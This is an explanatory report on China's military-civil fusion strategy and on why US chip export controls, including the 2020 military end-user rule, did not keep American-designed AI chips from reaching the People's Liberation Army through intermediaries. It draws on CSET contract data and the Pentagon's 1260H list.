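# Military-civil fusion in China and why earlier chip export controls failed to keep advanced chips from its military

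## What military-civil fusion is, and how the United States controls chip exports

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is China's national strategy of integrating its civilian and defence sectors so that each can use the other's technology, people and resources. The strategy complicates export controls because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can end up using advanced chips that were sold to a civilian company or university. The buyer may later win a military contract, share a laboratory with a military institute or resell the chips. A rule that bars sales only to military buyers may not prevent this, because the buyer named in the sale documents is civilian.

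### From Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping

Chinese planners told defence factories to combine military and civilian work as early as the 1950s, as Stone (2021) records in *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology*, a glossary for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping made this an economic programme. He introduced civil-military integration (军民结合) and said that year that the arms industry should give at least half its capacity to civilian goods, rising to two-thirds once automation had spread. During the 1980s the industry put more than 3 billion yuan into 475 civilian production lines, and some arms makers became household names for motorcycles, cars and televisions. The government also cut some defence research academies' state research money by two-thirds for 1985 and told the industry to fund military research from civilian sales.

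Under Deng, the arms industry was supposed to help the civilian economy. Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s, still put economic growth first but also began looking for ways the PLA could draw strength from civilian infrastructure, logistics and education. His successor, Hu Jintao, introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The change from "combination" to "fusion" was deliberate. Stone quotes an executive of China's state aircraft-engine maker who likened the older term to parts bolted together and the newer one to a chemical reaction.

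Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, when he called on China's annual parliamentary session to "deeply implement" it, according to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article in The Diplomat. In 2017 the Communist Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi as director, and every province then created its own. The central commission has 26 senior members from the Party leadership, the cabinet and the military command, according to *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025). The Party also wrote the strategy into its charter in October 2017. A fuller strategy outline reportedly followed in 2018, but the Party has never published it in full, so outsiders know more about how fusion is organised than about its targets.

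### How fusion works

State-owned conglomerates have long dominated China's arms industry, and one aim of fusion is to make them compete. In 2015 the PLA's Equipment Development Department opened a website for its purchasing notices, so that companies with no military connections could see what the armed forces wanted and bid to supply it. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania's 2023 testimony to a US congressional commission, describes other ways for new suppliers to enter the market. A PLA unit that started in Shenzhen, apparently modelled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, looks for commercial products it can adapt quickly, including drone swarms. The armed forces also run competitions for unmanned vehicles and boats. McFaul and colleagues judge that the reforms have had mixed success in promoting competition.

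Joint research brings universities into military-civil fusion. In 2018 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main civilian research body, agreed to run joint projects with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Tianjin's city government set up an AI fusion centre with ties to a national supercomputing centre and a partnership with the same military academy. Several hundred universities have signed up for fusion programmes, according to Lee, and must reorganise to meet state secrecy rules and accept repeated inspections. This is awkward for exporters because a university buys chips for its chemists, its language researchers and its defence laboratory through one purchasing office.

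To fund technology transfer, the Ministry of Finance created a national fusion investment fund, and provinces launched their own. One fund announced about 30.2 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) in 2016, though Kania warns that funds may not have invested the sums they announced. There is less public evidence about shared technical standards, which let a factory make one component for both civilian and military equipment. An unsigned commentary, *Military-Civil Fusion in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, describes the 2026 plan as calling for common standards and a "green channel" to carry civilian advances into military use. The commentary is weak evidence for these details, though the aim fits the rest of the strategy.

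American officials have described military-civil fusion as compulsory. Vice President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the claim three months later. Kania, however, told the commission that although the Party could force a company to hand over technology, its policies had relied mainly on incentives. She expected the share of technology companies actively working with the PLA to stay limited in the near term. This matters to export policy because an exporter could treat every customer alike if the law made all Chinese companies military suppliers. If contracts and subsidies draw in only some of them, most sales are harmless, but the exporter cannot tell in advance which ones are not.

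### The term fades and the policy stays

Beijing now says little about military-civil fusion. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, writes that the authorities censored the term in 2019 after foreign criticism. The two latest Five-Year Plans, from 2021 and 2026, do not set out the strategy by name. The Wire China (2024), a business magazine, found that listed companies had also obscured the name of a state fusion fund in their disclosures.

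There is good evidence that the work continued. The 2021 plan promised deeper "military-civil" collaboration in artificial intelligence and quantum technology, but without the word "fusion". *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that the strategy stayed in the Party charter after the 2022 revision and that the office of Shandong's provincial commission was still operating in 2025. A Qingdao laboratory shared by a civilian marine institute and the PLA Navy's submarine academy dropped the phrase from its name but continued its research on undersea warfare. McFaul and colleagues are more cautious about motive and call the reasons for the silence unclear, but also find the aims unchanged.

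The blander phrase "integrated national strategic system" has partly replaced "military-civil fusion". Xi first used it in 2017, at a meeting of the fusion commission. Cheung regards the system as the successor to fusion, with a wider scope and the same commission in charge. He counted fewer than 20 appearances of the phrase a year on average in five official outlets from 2017 to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023.

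The phrase has since entered Chinese law through the revised National Defence Mobilisation Law, which the legislature adopted on 28 August 2026 and which took effect on 1 October. People's Daily published the text in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Article 2 defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength in response to a threat. Article 4 commits the state to consolidating the integrated strategic system, and Article 8 commits it to using advanced technology in mobilisation. Organisations and citizens must prepare in peacetime and carry out assigned tasks once the state orders mobilisation. This is a legal duty, but it is for emergencies and falls short of the everyday obligation that Pence described. *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, dismissed foreign talk of "military expansion" and said the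 2010 law no longer suited China's economy or modern warfare.

### Why the PLA wants AI chips

The PLA calls its current modernisation intelligentization (智能化), which means building AI into weapons, command, intelligence and logistics. Lee describes the aim as automating more of the force and shortening the time between seeing something and acting on it, with 2035 as the target date for an intelligentized force. This covers software that identifies ships in satellite images, autonomous vehicles, language models that sort reports, and systems that plan fuel and ammunition deliveries.

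All of these need compute, the processing capacity for training or running AI models. An AI chip is a processor suited to that work, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) such as Nvidia's A100, H100 or H200. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that handle varied instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simple cores that do the same arithmetic at the same time. This suits neural networks, which consist mostly of large grids of numbers, called weights, that a computer must multiply repeatedly.

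Training sets the weights. The computer runs a large batch of text or images through the network, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly, then repeats the cycle with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens that makes:

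6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A single H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need about 500 years. Ten thousand of them would need about 18 days if fast links let them exchange results without long waits.

Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. It takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 140 billion operations in this example, which one chip can do in a fraction of a second. Memory is the tighter limit. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, which just fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A military institute that wants to train a leading model from scratch therefore needs a shipment too big to hide easily, while running somebody else's model takes only a handful of chips. Export controls are much more likely to stop the large order than the small one.

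The other, older reason is simulation. To model the air around a fighter's wing or the inside of a nuclear explosion, engineers divide the space into millions of small cells and compute how pressure, heat and motion in each cell affect its neighbours from one instant to the next. The hardware that multiplies a neural network's weights also suits this job because it can work on many cells at once. Simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, while AI can use 16 bits or fewer, but the A100 and H100 handle both. China announced a halt to nuclear test explosions in 1996, which made computation more valuable to its weapon designers. The overlap worried US officials before the AI boom. In 2015, the United States restricted exports to China's National University of Defense Technology over its supercomputing work and related nuclear activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.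 Export Controls and China* (2025).

China's armed forces also need many simpler chips for radios, radars and missiles. Yifei Zhu's *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion* (Institute for Security and Development Policy, 2026) describes how the country's chip industry began under military control in Mao's time and became largely civilian, and how fusion now steers those civilian firms back towards defence needs. Zhu is uncertain whether this will get China past its remaining technical bottlenecks. Until it does, foreign AI chips will remain useful to China.

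### Items, end users and end uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its main tool is requiring exporters to get a licence, or government permission, before shipping. Most exports don't need a licence, but the product, the customer or the purpose can make one necessary. Allen and Goldston (2025) sort the controls along these lines in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*.

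A control by item applies to a product whoever the customer is. BIS's Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical traits, and for AI chips the most important trait is computing performance. If a chip fits the description, the exporter needs a licence for every destination the rule covers. When BIS writes such a rule for one country, it is called a country-wide control. BIS imposed one on AI chips for China in October 2022, partly because fusion makes civilian and military buyers hard to separate.

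End-user controls restrict exports based on who the customer is. The best known is the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. Another is the military end-user rule, which requires a licence to export certain goods to military users in China and some other countries. Until it tightened its policy in 2020, BIS waived this requirement for Chinese military companies if the goods were for non-military use.

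A list of company names goes out of date quickly. The Congressional Research Service observed in September 2025 that an Entity List entry covered only the named parts of a firm. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, was already on the list when it sold its Honor business to a government consortium in November 2020. It reportedly transferred research teams and technology to Honor as well. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers.

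A control by end use starts from the purpose, and can catch goods that otherwise need no licence at all. Almost any item, down to an ordinary pump, requires one if it might help make weapons of mass destruction. The weak point is knowledge. American companies must look into warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, but their liability depends on what they knew about the final use. (Allen and Goldston add a fourth kind of control, on services, which restricts what American people and companies may do to help certain foreign projects even when no controlled goods change hands.)

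An exporter that needs a licence may still be granted one. BIS reviews the item, the destination, the customer and the purpose, and its rules often set a default outcome. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant shows why the case deserves an exception. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless there is a reason to refuse, and under case-by-case review there is no default. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration soon withdrew, set a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea, and a presumption of approval for vetted data centres in most of the rest of the world. Because the default is a policy choice, a government can loosen a control considerably without removing any chips from the control list.

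These controls would not work without the foreign direct product rule, because American companies design most leading AI chips but factories in Asia make them. The rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. BIS widened the rule in 2020 to cover chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, and in later years to cover more chips and chipmaking machines. Because almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, the rule could be applied to almost any advanced chip. Enforcement abroad is harder, and Allen and Goldston stress how much it depends on allied governments, many of which have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule.

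### One chip from designer to user

Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip and sends the design files to a factory in Taiwan. US rules cover technology as well as goods, so sending the files is already an export, though to a friendly destination. The factory makes the chip with American machines. The finished chip has never been in the United States, but the foreign direct product rule can bring it under US jurisdiction before it leaves the factory.

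The factory ships the chip to a distributor in Singapore, and a trading company in Shanghai orders it. The trading company is an intermediary, which buys chips and passes them on so that the final user never deals with the exporter. Under the item control, the distributor needs a licence if the chip's performance is above the limit for China, even if the customer is a hospital. If the chip is below the limit, the distributor checks the customer's name against the Entity List, asks what the chip is for, finds nothing wrong and ships it.

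A month later the trading company sells the chip to a university laboratory that works on missile guidance. If the university is on the Entity List, the sale needs a US licence even though both parties are in China, because American rules cover transfers within a country as well as exports to it. But of the companies that handled the chip, only the trading company knows about this sale. The designer in California sold the chip to a distributor in Singapore, which sold it to the trading company. BIS could in principle send someone to check where the chip went. However, nobody applied for a licence for this chip, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting even the users in China whose purchases it licensed.

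## Who sells AI to the Chinese military: the contract awards of 2023 and 2024

The PLA publishes some of its contract awards, and these notices are probably the best public evidence of whether military-civil fusion exists outside policy documents. They list hundreds of suppliers, many of them civilian. McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services from January 2023 to December 2024, the largest such set they know of in public research.

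### How CSET sorted the suppliers

The researchers first searched military notices for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then checked each candidate's project title against a longer keyword list and used an OpenAI language model to compare the purchase with their definition of AI. A person decided when the two checks disagreed. Their broad definition excludes medical systems but includes drones, virtual-reality training, data processing and hardware that might support AI. The title keywords include general words such as "data", "server" and "simulation", so some of these contracts may involve little AI.

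The notices list 3,789 organisations as bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues focused on the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. They sorted these into three groups based on how the organisations described themselves: state-owned companies, research institutions (universities and laboratories outside the state companies), and "nontraditional vendors" (companies that reported no state owner). A Pentagon advisory board uses the last term for firms that do not normally work in defence, but CSET's definition depends only on ownership, so a private company that had sold to the PLA for twenty years would still qualify.

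### Old suppliers at the top, new ones everywhere else

The table gives the results for the 338 repeat winners. The dollar figures cover only contracts with a published value, which leaves out about a fifth of the contracts won by companies and more than a third of those won by research institutions.

| | Suppliers | Total contract value | Average contract | Share of bids won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
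| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |

China's established defence suppliers still lead, with state-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions taking eleven of the top fifteen places. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, won 90.

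Another 114 contracts went to the Seven Sons of National Defence (国防七子), a group of public universities that have long done weapons research and answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They are Northwestern Polytechnical University, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven won AI contracts, and Northwestern Polytechnical won the most, with 33. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model how a swarm of underwater drones could keep formation while its mission changes.

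Below the top ranks, most of the contract winners are nontraditional vendors. They make up nearly three-quarters of the 338 and together won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Most are small, and two-thirds started after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was making fusion a national strategy. Their contracts were also small, so they received about a quarter of the money in the table, while the 40 state-owned companies received over 60 percent.

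The similar success rates in the last column suggest that state companies faced real competition for this work, which would be a change from the past. But each notice names at most three bidders, so the true success rates must be lower for everyone, and nobody outside the PLA knows whether they are also similar.

The most important finding for export controls is that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions are not under US sanctions, so an exporter that checked their names against US lists would usually find no match.

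### A university, a drone maker and a speech company

Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 of the contracts, the most of any university outside the Seven Sons that McFaul and colleagues single out. It is one of the world's better-known centres of AI research and has no direct affiliation with the military. In November 2023 the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to study how to control a neural network's decision-making module. The university had already signed research agreements with the state aircraft and shipbuilding conglomerates, and its president had praised its work on military-civil fusion in a 2022 speech. The University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong after a congressional committee cited the Chinese university's defence ties in September 2024.

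An exporter that did its homework could have found those agreements and that speech, though not which of the university's laboratories wanted its chips.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone company, won only six contracts but comes closest to what fusion's planners intended. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, who had helped design two fighter jets, founded it in 2016. Two provincial-level governments then invested in it. Tengden has since sold the PLA Rocket Force its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. The government investments also show that a firm classed as "nontraditional" may still have close ties to the state.

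The most successful nontraditional vendor was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives. BIS faced much the same problem when Huawei sold Honor.

### Limits of the award notices

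McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified purchases or to contracts that the PLA offers by invitation, and they do not claim that the notices they studied are representative. The 2,090 notices with a published value total $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each, which is small for a country that spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. Many of the contracts are for a prototype, a simulation or a piece of software. An award notice does not prove that the supplier delivered anything, and it contains fewer technical details than requests for bids, some of which specify Nvidia chips or particular language models by name.

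Chinese corporate structures are opaque, and the researchers expect that many nontraditional vendors have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The true number of independent companies is therefore probably lower than 243.

The data also cannot show that fusion policy caused any of this. China's civilian technology industry grew enormously over the same two decades, and the PLA might have found more private suppliers without a special strategy. Testing this would require similar figures from before the reforms, which CSET does not have. Within the period, the PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of a fifth.

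### The case that Washington overstates fusion

Two years before the first of these contracts, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that American officials had mistaken military-civil fusion, which was still a goal, for something China had already achieved. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) is their policy brief for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

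Some analysts see fusion as a sign of weakness. Chinese leaders keep relaunching the policy because state conglomerates have kept their monopolies and earlier attempts to bring in private firms largely failed. A private company could spend several years and up to a million yuan (about $141,000) getting the licences for defence work. Companies with foreign investors could not get them, which ruled out many of the big technology firms that worried Washington. Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in auxiliary roles, up from under 1 percent in 2010.

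Kania and Laskai also found no law requiring companies to take part. The legislature had a draft fusion law by 2018 but made little progress on it, and Chinese experts complained that the lack of a legal basis was holding the strategy back. Other security laws impose duties so vague that officials could perhaps stretch them to cover military technology. But Chinese companies sometimes resist even direct requests. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it gave them paper printouts. Kania and Laskai doubt that the Party could run a defence industry by force, since a modern weapon depends on thousands of willing suppliers.

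Comparison with the United States is another reason for less alarm about Chinese military-civil fusion. Chinese experts use the same term for American practice and think the United States has achieved the most with it. Kania and Laskai cite the integrated circuit, GPS and the internet as products of the American system, and warn that officials who condemn fusion in principle risk being accused of hypocrisy. The United States has since moved further in this direction, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Asia Times noted these awards in an article on both countries' growing reliance on private AI companies.

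In CNAS's *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021), Kania and Laskai still called the concerns about military-civil fusion legitimate and noted that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. They objected to broad remedies and wanted the US government to concentrate on the riskiest relationships, which they thought feasible because many of the institutions that worked with the PLA advertised it. In 2023 Kania told Congress's China commission that fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy, with the most potential in newer fields such as space, robotics and AI.

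The CSET data support much of this argument. State companies still take most of the money. Thousands of organisations compete for small contracts, apparently because winning one can bring subsidies, better margins than civilian sales and access to further, unadvertised PLA work. They seem to be responding to incentives much more than to the compulsion that Pence and Pompeo described. The data also do not contradict the 2 percent estimate, since a few hundred repeat suppliers are very few in an economy of China's size and CSET did not try to measure what share of the technology industry works for the PLA.

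The contract awards give less support to the argument for narrow targeting. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, publishes a tracker that rates Chinese universities by their defence ties. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, the tracker rated 14 as medium or low risk and did not cover another eight. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which is not in the tracker, won a contract for prototype hardware to help drone swarms navigate together. Tengden's combat drone is also hard to describe as auxiliary.

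Award notices also give chip exporters little warning, because they identify a supplier only after it has won the contract, when it may already own the chips.

That is a reason to control the chips themselves, but not to cut every tie. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket limits on research with Chinese universities could damage American science. Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks CSET republished, "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy."

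### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021, passed by Congress, also requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States and to update it every year until the end of 2030. A company can qualify through ties to the PLA or as a "military-civil fusion contributor". The contributor category is so wide that affiliation with China's industry ministry can be enough, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) explains.

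The Pentagon posted a new version of its 1260H list of Chinese military companies in February 2026, withdrew it without explanation and issued a nearly identical one in June. The list grew from 134 entries in 2025 to 188, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. The additions included the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, the carmaker BYD, and Baidu, which runs China's main search engine.

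In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon justifies listing Alibaba and Baidu by describing them as indirectly affiliated with the agency that manages state-owned companies, and as contributors to military-civil fusion because they are affiliated with the industry ministry. BYD's entry adds a link to a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. None of the three entries mentions a military contract. The industry ministry supervises the Seven Sons, but it also regulates much of China's civilian technology industry, so affiliation with it is weak evidence of military work. The Pentagon may have better evidence, since the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list.

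The Pentagon is more specific about JOUAV, a drone maker, which it describes as directly affiliated with the PLA. JOUAV has 12 contracts in CSET's data, mostly for drones and related equipment, which fits that description.

The allegations against Alibaba are more detailed. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that a White House memo accused the company of giving the PLA customer data and information about unpatched software flaws. Alibaba rejected the accusation. Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the 1260H listing "arbitrary and capricious" and denied that the company was part of any fusion strategy. Baidu and BYD also rejected their inclusion. Alibaba sued in federal court in California in June, and *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports its complaint that it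 was already losing backers in the United States.

Courts have ruled both for and against the Pentagon in such cases. In 2021 a judge threw out its listing of the phone maker Xiaomi under an older law because the Pentagon had not adequately shown that the PLA owned, controlled or was affiliated with the company. In September 2025 another judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI, finding that it contributed to China's defence industry. Nine Republican committee and subcommittee chairmen in Congress recounted both rulings in a letter urging the Pentagon to list more companies (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025).

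Their evidence varied widely in strength. Against the robot maker Unitree, they cited a military exercise in which the PLA fielded one of the company's robot dogs with a rifle attached. Part of their case against RoboSense, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, was that its founders had doctorates from Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons. The Pentagon added both companies to its 1260H list in June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

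Listing has fewer legal effects than the list's name suggests. The Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts directly with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that the ban on indirect purchases starts a year later. The Pentagon also cannot hire contractors that use a listed company's lobbyists. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) observes that the immediate effect may be small because of the kinds of companies on the list. Listing also makes the Treasury more likely to bar American investors from buying a company's shares, but that takes a separate decision.

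The list imposes no sanctions or export ban of its own, according to Morrison Foerster, so it does not stop anyone from selling a chip to Alibaba. It can still affect the checks an exporter has to make. BIS said that a customer's presence on an earlier Pentagon list was a red flag, which obliged the seller to find out whether the military end-user rule applied. The most powerful AI chips need a licence for China whether or not the buyer is listed.

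Many of the suppliers that CSET found cannot appear on the Pentagon's list, because it covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. In June 2026, the Pentagon removed ten companies after deciding that they did not meet this requirement. The list includes JOUAV, which has customers in 40 countries, but it cannot include a software firm in Chengdu that sells only within China, however many PLA contracts that firm wins.

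## The 97 AI chips of 2020 that needed no export licence

The military end-user rule, which BIS tightened in June 2020, was then one of Washington's main tools for keeping ordinary commercial chips away from the PLA. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study by Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of CSET, counts 97 AI chips that PLA units and state-owned arms companies ordered in 24 public contracts during 2020. Probably none of these chips would have needed an export licence from the United States or any other government under the rules in force when the study came out.

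### How CSET found the chips

The researchers began with 66,321 purchase records. Zafar describes how they narrowed these down in *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*, an article for the technology site Wccftech. Of the records, 21,088 sought equipment, which is why some accounts of the study mention about 21,000 contracts. A keyword search of those for processors, GPUs and similar terms left 323, of which 24 explicitly asked for AI chips. At most eleven of the 24 stated a quantity, so the total of 97 probably leaves out chips that the other contracts ordered.

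Besides GPUs, CSET counted two other kinds of AI chip. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has circuits that can be reconfigured after manufacture, which makes it useful in radar and radio equipment as well as for neural networks. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is built for one job, which for some ASICs is neural-network arithmetic. The American companies Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi had designed nearly all of the 97 chips. CSET also searched for orders of advanced AI chips designed by Huawei's HiSilicon and four other Chinese companies, and found none.

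This is thin evidence of what the PLA owned. CSET could not tell whether any of the chips arrived, though it judged the suppliers capable of delivering them. Over the same months the PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts, according to Zafar, and any of those could have included AI chips. The search would probably also have missed a server whose description did not name the chips inside. CSET wrote in a short summary of the study that the cases "prove" that the Chinese military gets American-designed chips through intermediaries, but they prove only that it ordered them that way.

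The absence of Chinese chips is even weaker evidence. eeNews Europe's *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China says report* points out that classified purchases might show a different mix, and an army worried about American tampering would have reason to buy Chinese chips for its most secret systems. CSET also claimed more broadly that the PLA's progress in AI largely depends on continued access to AI chips. The twenty-four contracts are consistent with this claim but cannot establish it.

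Ninety-seven chips is also a very small number. Training the 70-billion-weight model described earlier would take about five years even on 97 of Nvidia's H100s, which did not exist in 2020. Smaller models need far less computing power, and one server is enough to train some image-recognition networks. But the licensing rules did not depend on quantity. One of the contracts was for four Intel processors, and a supplier that could sell those without a licence could also have sold thousands.

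### The military end-user rule

Since June 2007 American exporters had needed a licence to send certain goods to China for a "military end use", such as building a weapon, regardless of who was buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) took effect on 29 June 2020 and extended the requirement to any sale of the listed goods to a "military end user" in China, whatever the goods were for.

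The armed forces, the national police and government intelligence agencies counted as military end users. So did any person or organisation whose work was "intended to support" military end uses. BIS later said this could include state-owned companies and others that develop, produce, maintain or use military items, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues FAQs Relating to the Military End Use User Rules*. BIS also widened the definition of military end use. Previously, goods for the "use" of a weapon counted only if they served all six functions in the definition, including operation, maintenance and repair. After the change, any one was enough.

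The rule applied to a fixed list of goods, many of which otherwise needed no licence for China. Computers above a fairly low performance limit were already on the list. In 2020 BIS added more than a dozen categories, including a broad one for electronic devices and components.

Even for goods on the list, exporters needed a licence only if they had "knowledge", when they shipped them, that the goods were wholly or partly for a military use or user. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking is no defence. BIS could also tell a company directly that a particular sale needed a licence. Otherwise, until BIS published a Military End User List later in 2020, exporters had to work out for themselves which Chinese customers were military, as National Law Review's *US Commerce Names "Military End Users", Limits Access to Certain US Goods*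 explains. An exporter selling listed goods to a distributor with some military customers needed a licence only if it knew that the distributor meant to supply them for a military end use, according to JD Supra's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues Guidance on Rule*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed these applications with a presumption of denial. It had been receiving only two or three a year for military sales to China, Russia and Venezuela combined, and believed that the likelihood of refusal kept the number low. The rule therefore worked mainly by making companies give up sales that they knew to be military.

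### Why the chips probably needed no licence

Most of the orders in CSET's data were for GPUs, which US export rules barely restricted in 2020. The table follows *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020), an earlier CSET study of US chip export controls.

| Type of chip | Licence needed for any buyer in China? | Licence needed for a known military buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | No | Probably not |
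| FPGA | Yes, for some types | Yes, above performance limits |
| ASIC for AI | Unclear | Yes, above performance limits |
| Ordinary processor (CPU) | Mostly not | Yes, above performance limits |

It is legally unclear whether the military end-user rule covered GPUs. Read literally, the category of electronic devices that BIS added in 2020 arguably includes them. But manufacturers normally classify their own products, and AMD had put its GPUs in the residual class for goods that are not on the Commerce Control List. Khan thought the rule probably did not cover GPUs, and *Silicon Twist* treats them as uncontrolled.

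The rules covered many FPGAs, but only those under American jurisdiction. A listed FPGA shipped from a warehouse in California to a PLA unit needed a licence. CSET found that the military end-user rule did not apply if the same chip went directly from a factory in Taiwan to China, even though an American company had designed it. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea made the chips that the PLA was ordering.

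American design work did not bring a foreign-made chip under US rules, Khan explains. One test measured how much of a product's value came from American content, but intellectual property did not count once a factory had turned it into a physical chip. AMD could therefore send a processor design to Taiwan, and the finished processors could go to China outside US control. The foreign direct product rule could also bring a chip under US control, but at that time it generally applied only if the chip was made with highly controlled American technology or equipment. The rule's 2020 extension to Huawei's chips did not cover the PLA's suppliers.

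Apart from controls on some FPGAs, CSET found no other country that specifically regulated chip exports to China. Those FPGAs were on the common list of sensitive goods kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that includes South Korea. Taiwan cannot join because of its legal status but bases its own controls on the same list. The FPGA controls are presumably one reason why CSET wrote that "likely" none of the chips needed a licence.

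Part of this gap is still open. In July 2026 The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reported that companies in China could legally sell some Nvidia products even to universities on the Entity List, if the products came from outside the United States, fell below certain technical limits and did not contain too many controlled parts.

A controlled chip shipped from California might also have reached the PLA, because the exporter would not have been dealing with it directly. All the contracts went to seven Chinese intermediaries, none of which was on the Entity List or the Military End User List. The researchers thought Beijing Hengsheng Technology looked like a front company because dozens of other Beijing consultancies used its email addresses, which a careful exporter might have noticed. Sitonholy, from Tianjin, was harder to suspect. It supplied AI products to Chinese universities,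 and CSET believed it was an official Nvidia distributor.

Formally, the rule also covered resale inside China. Sitonholy or Beijing Hengsheng knew who had awarded the contract, and would have needed a licence to hand over any item the rule covered. Compliance therefore depended on the seller, which had the most to gain from ignoring the rule.

Fixing only one of these problems would not have been enough. If BIS had added GPUs to the military list in 2020, the controls would still not have covered chips shipped from Taiwan. If it had claimed jurisdiction over those too, exporters would still have sold them to distributors they had no reason to suspect.

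### AI systems that the PLA buys ready-made

The PLA can also benefit from a chip without owning it. It often buys commercial AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies, which use American-designed chips themselves.

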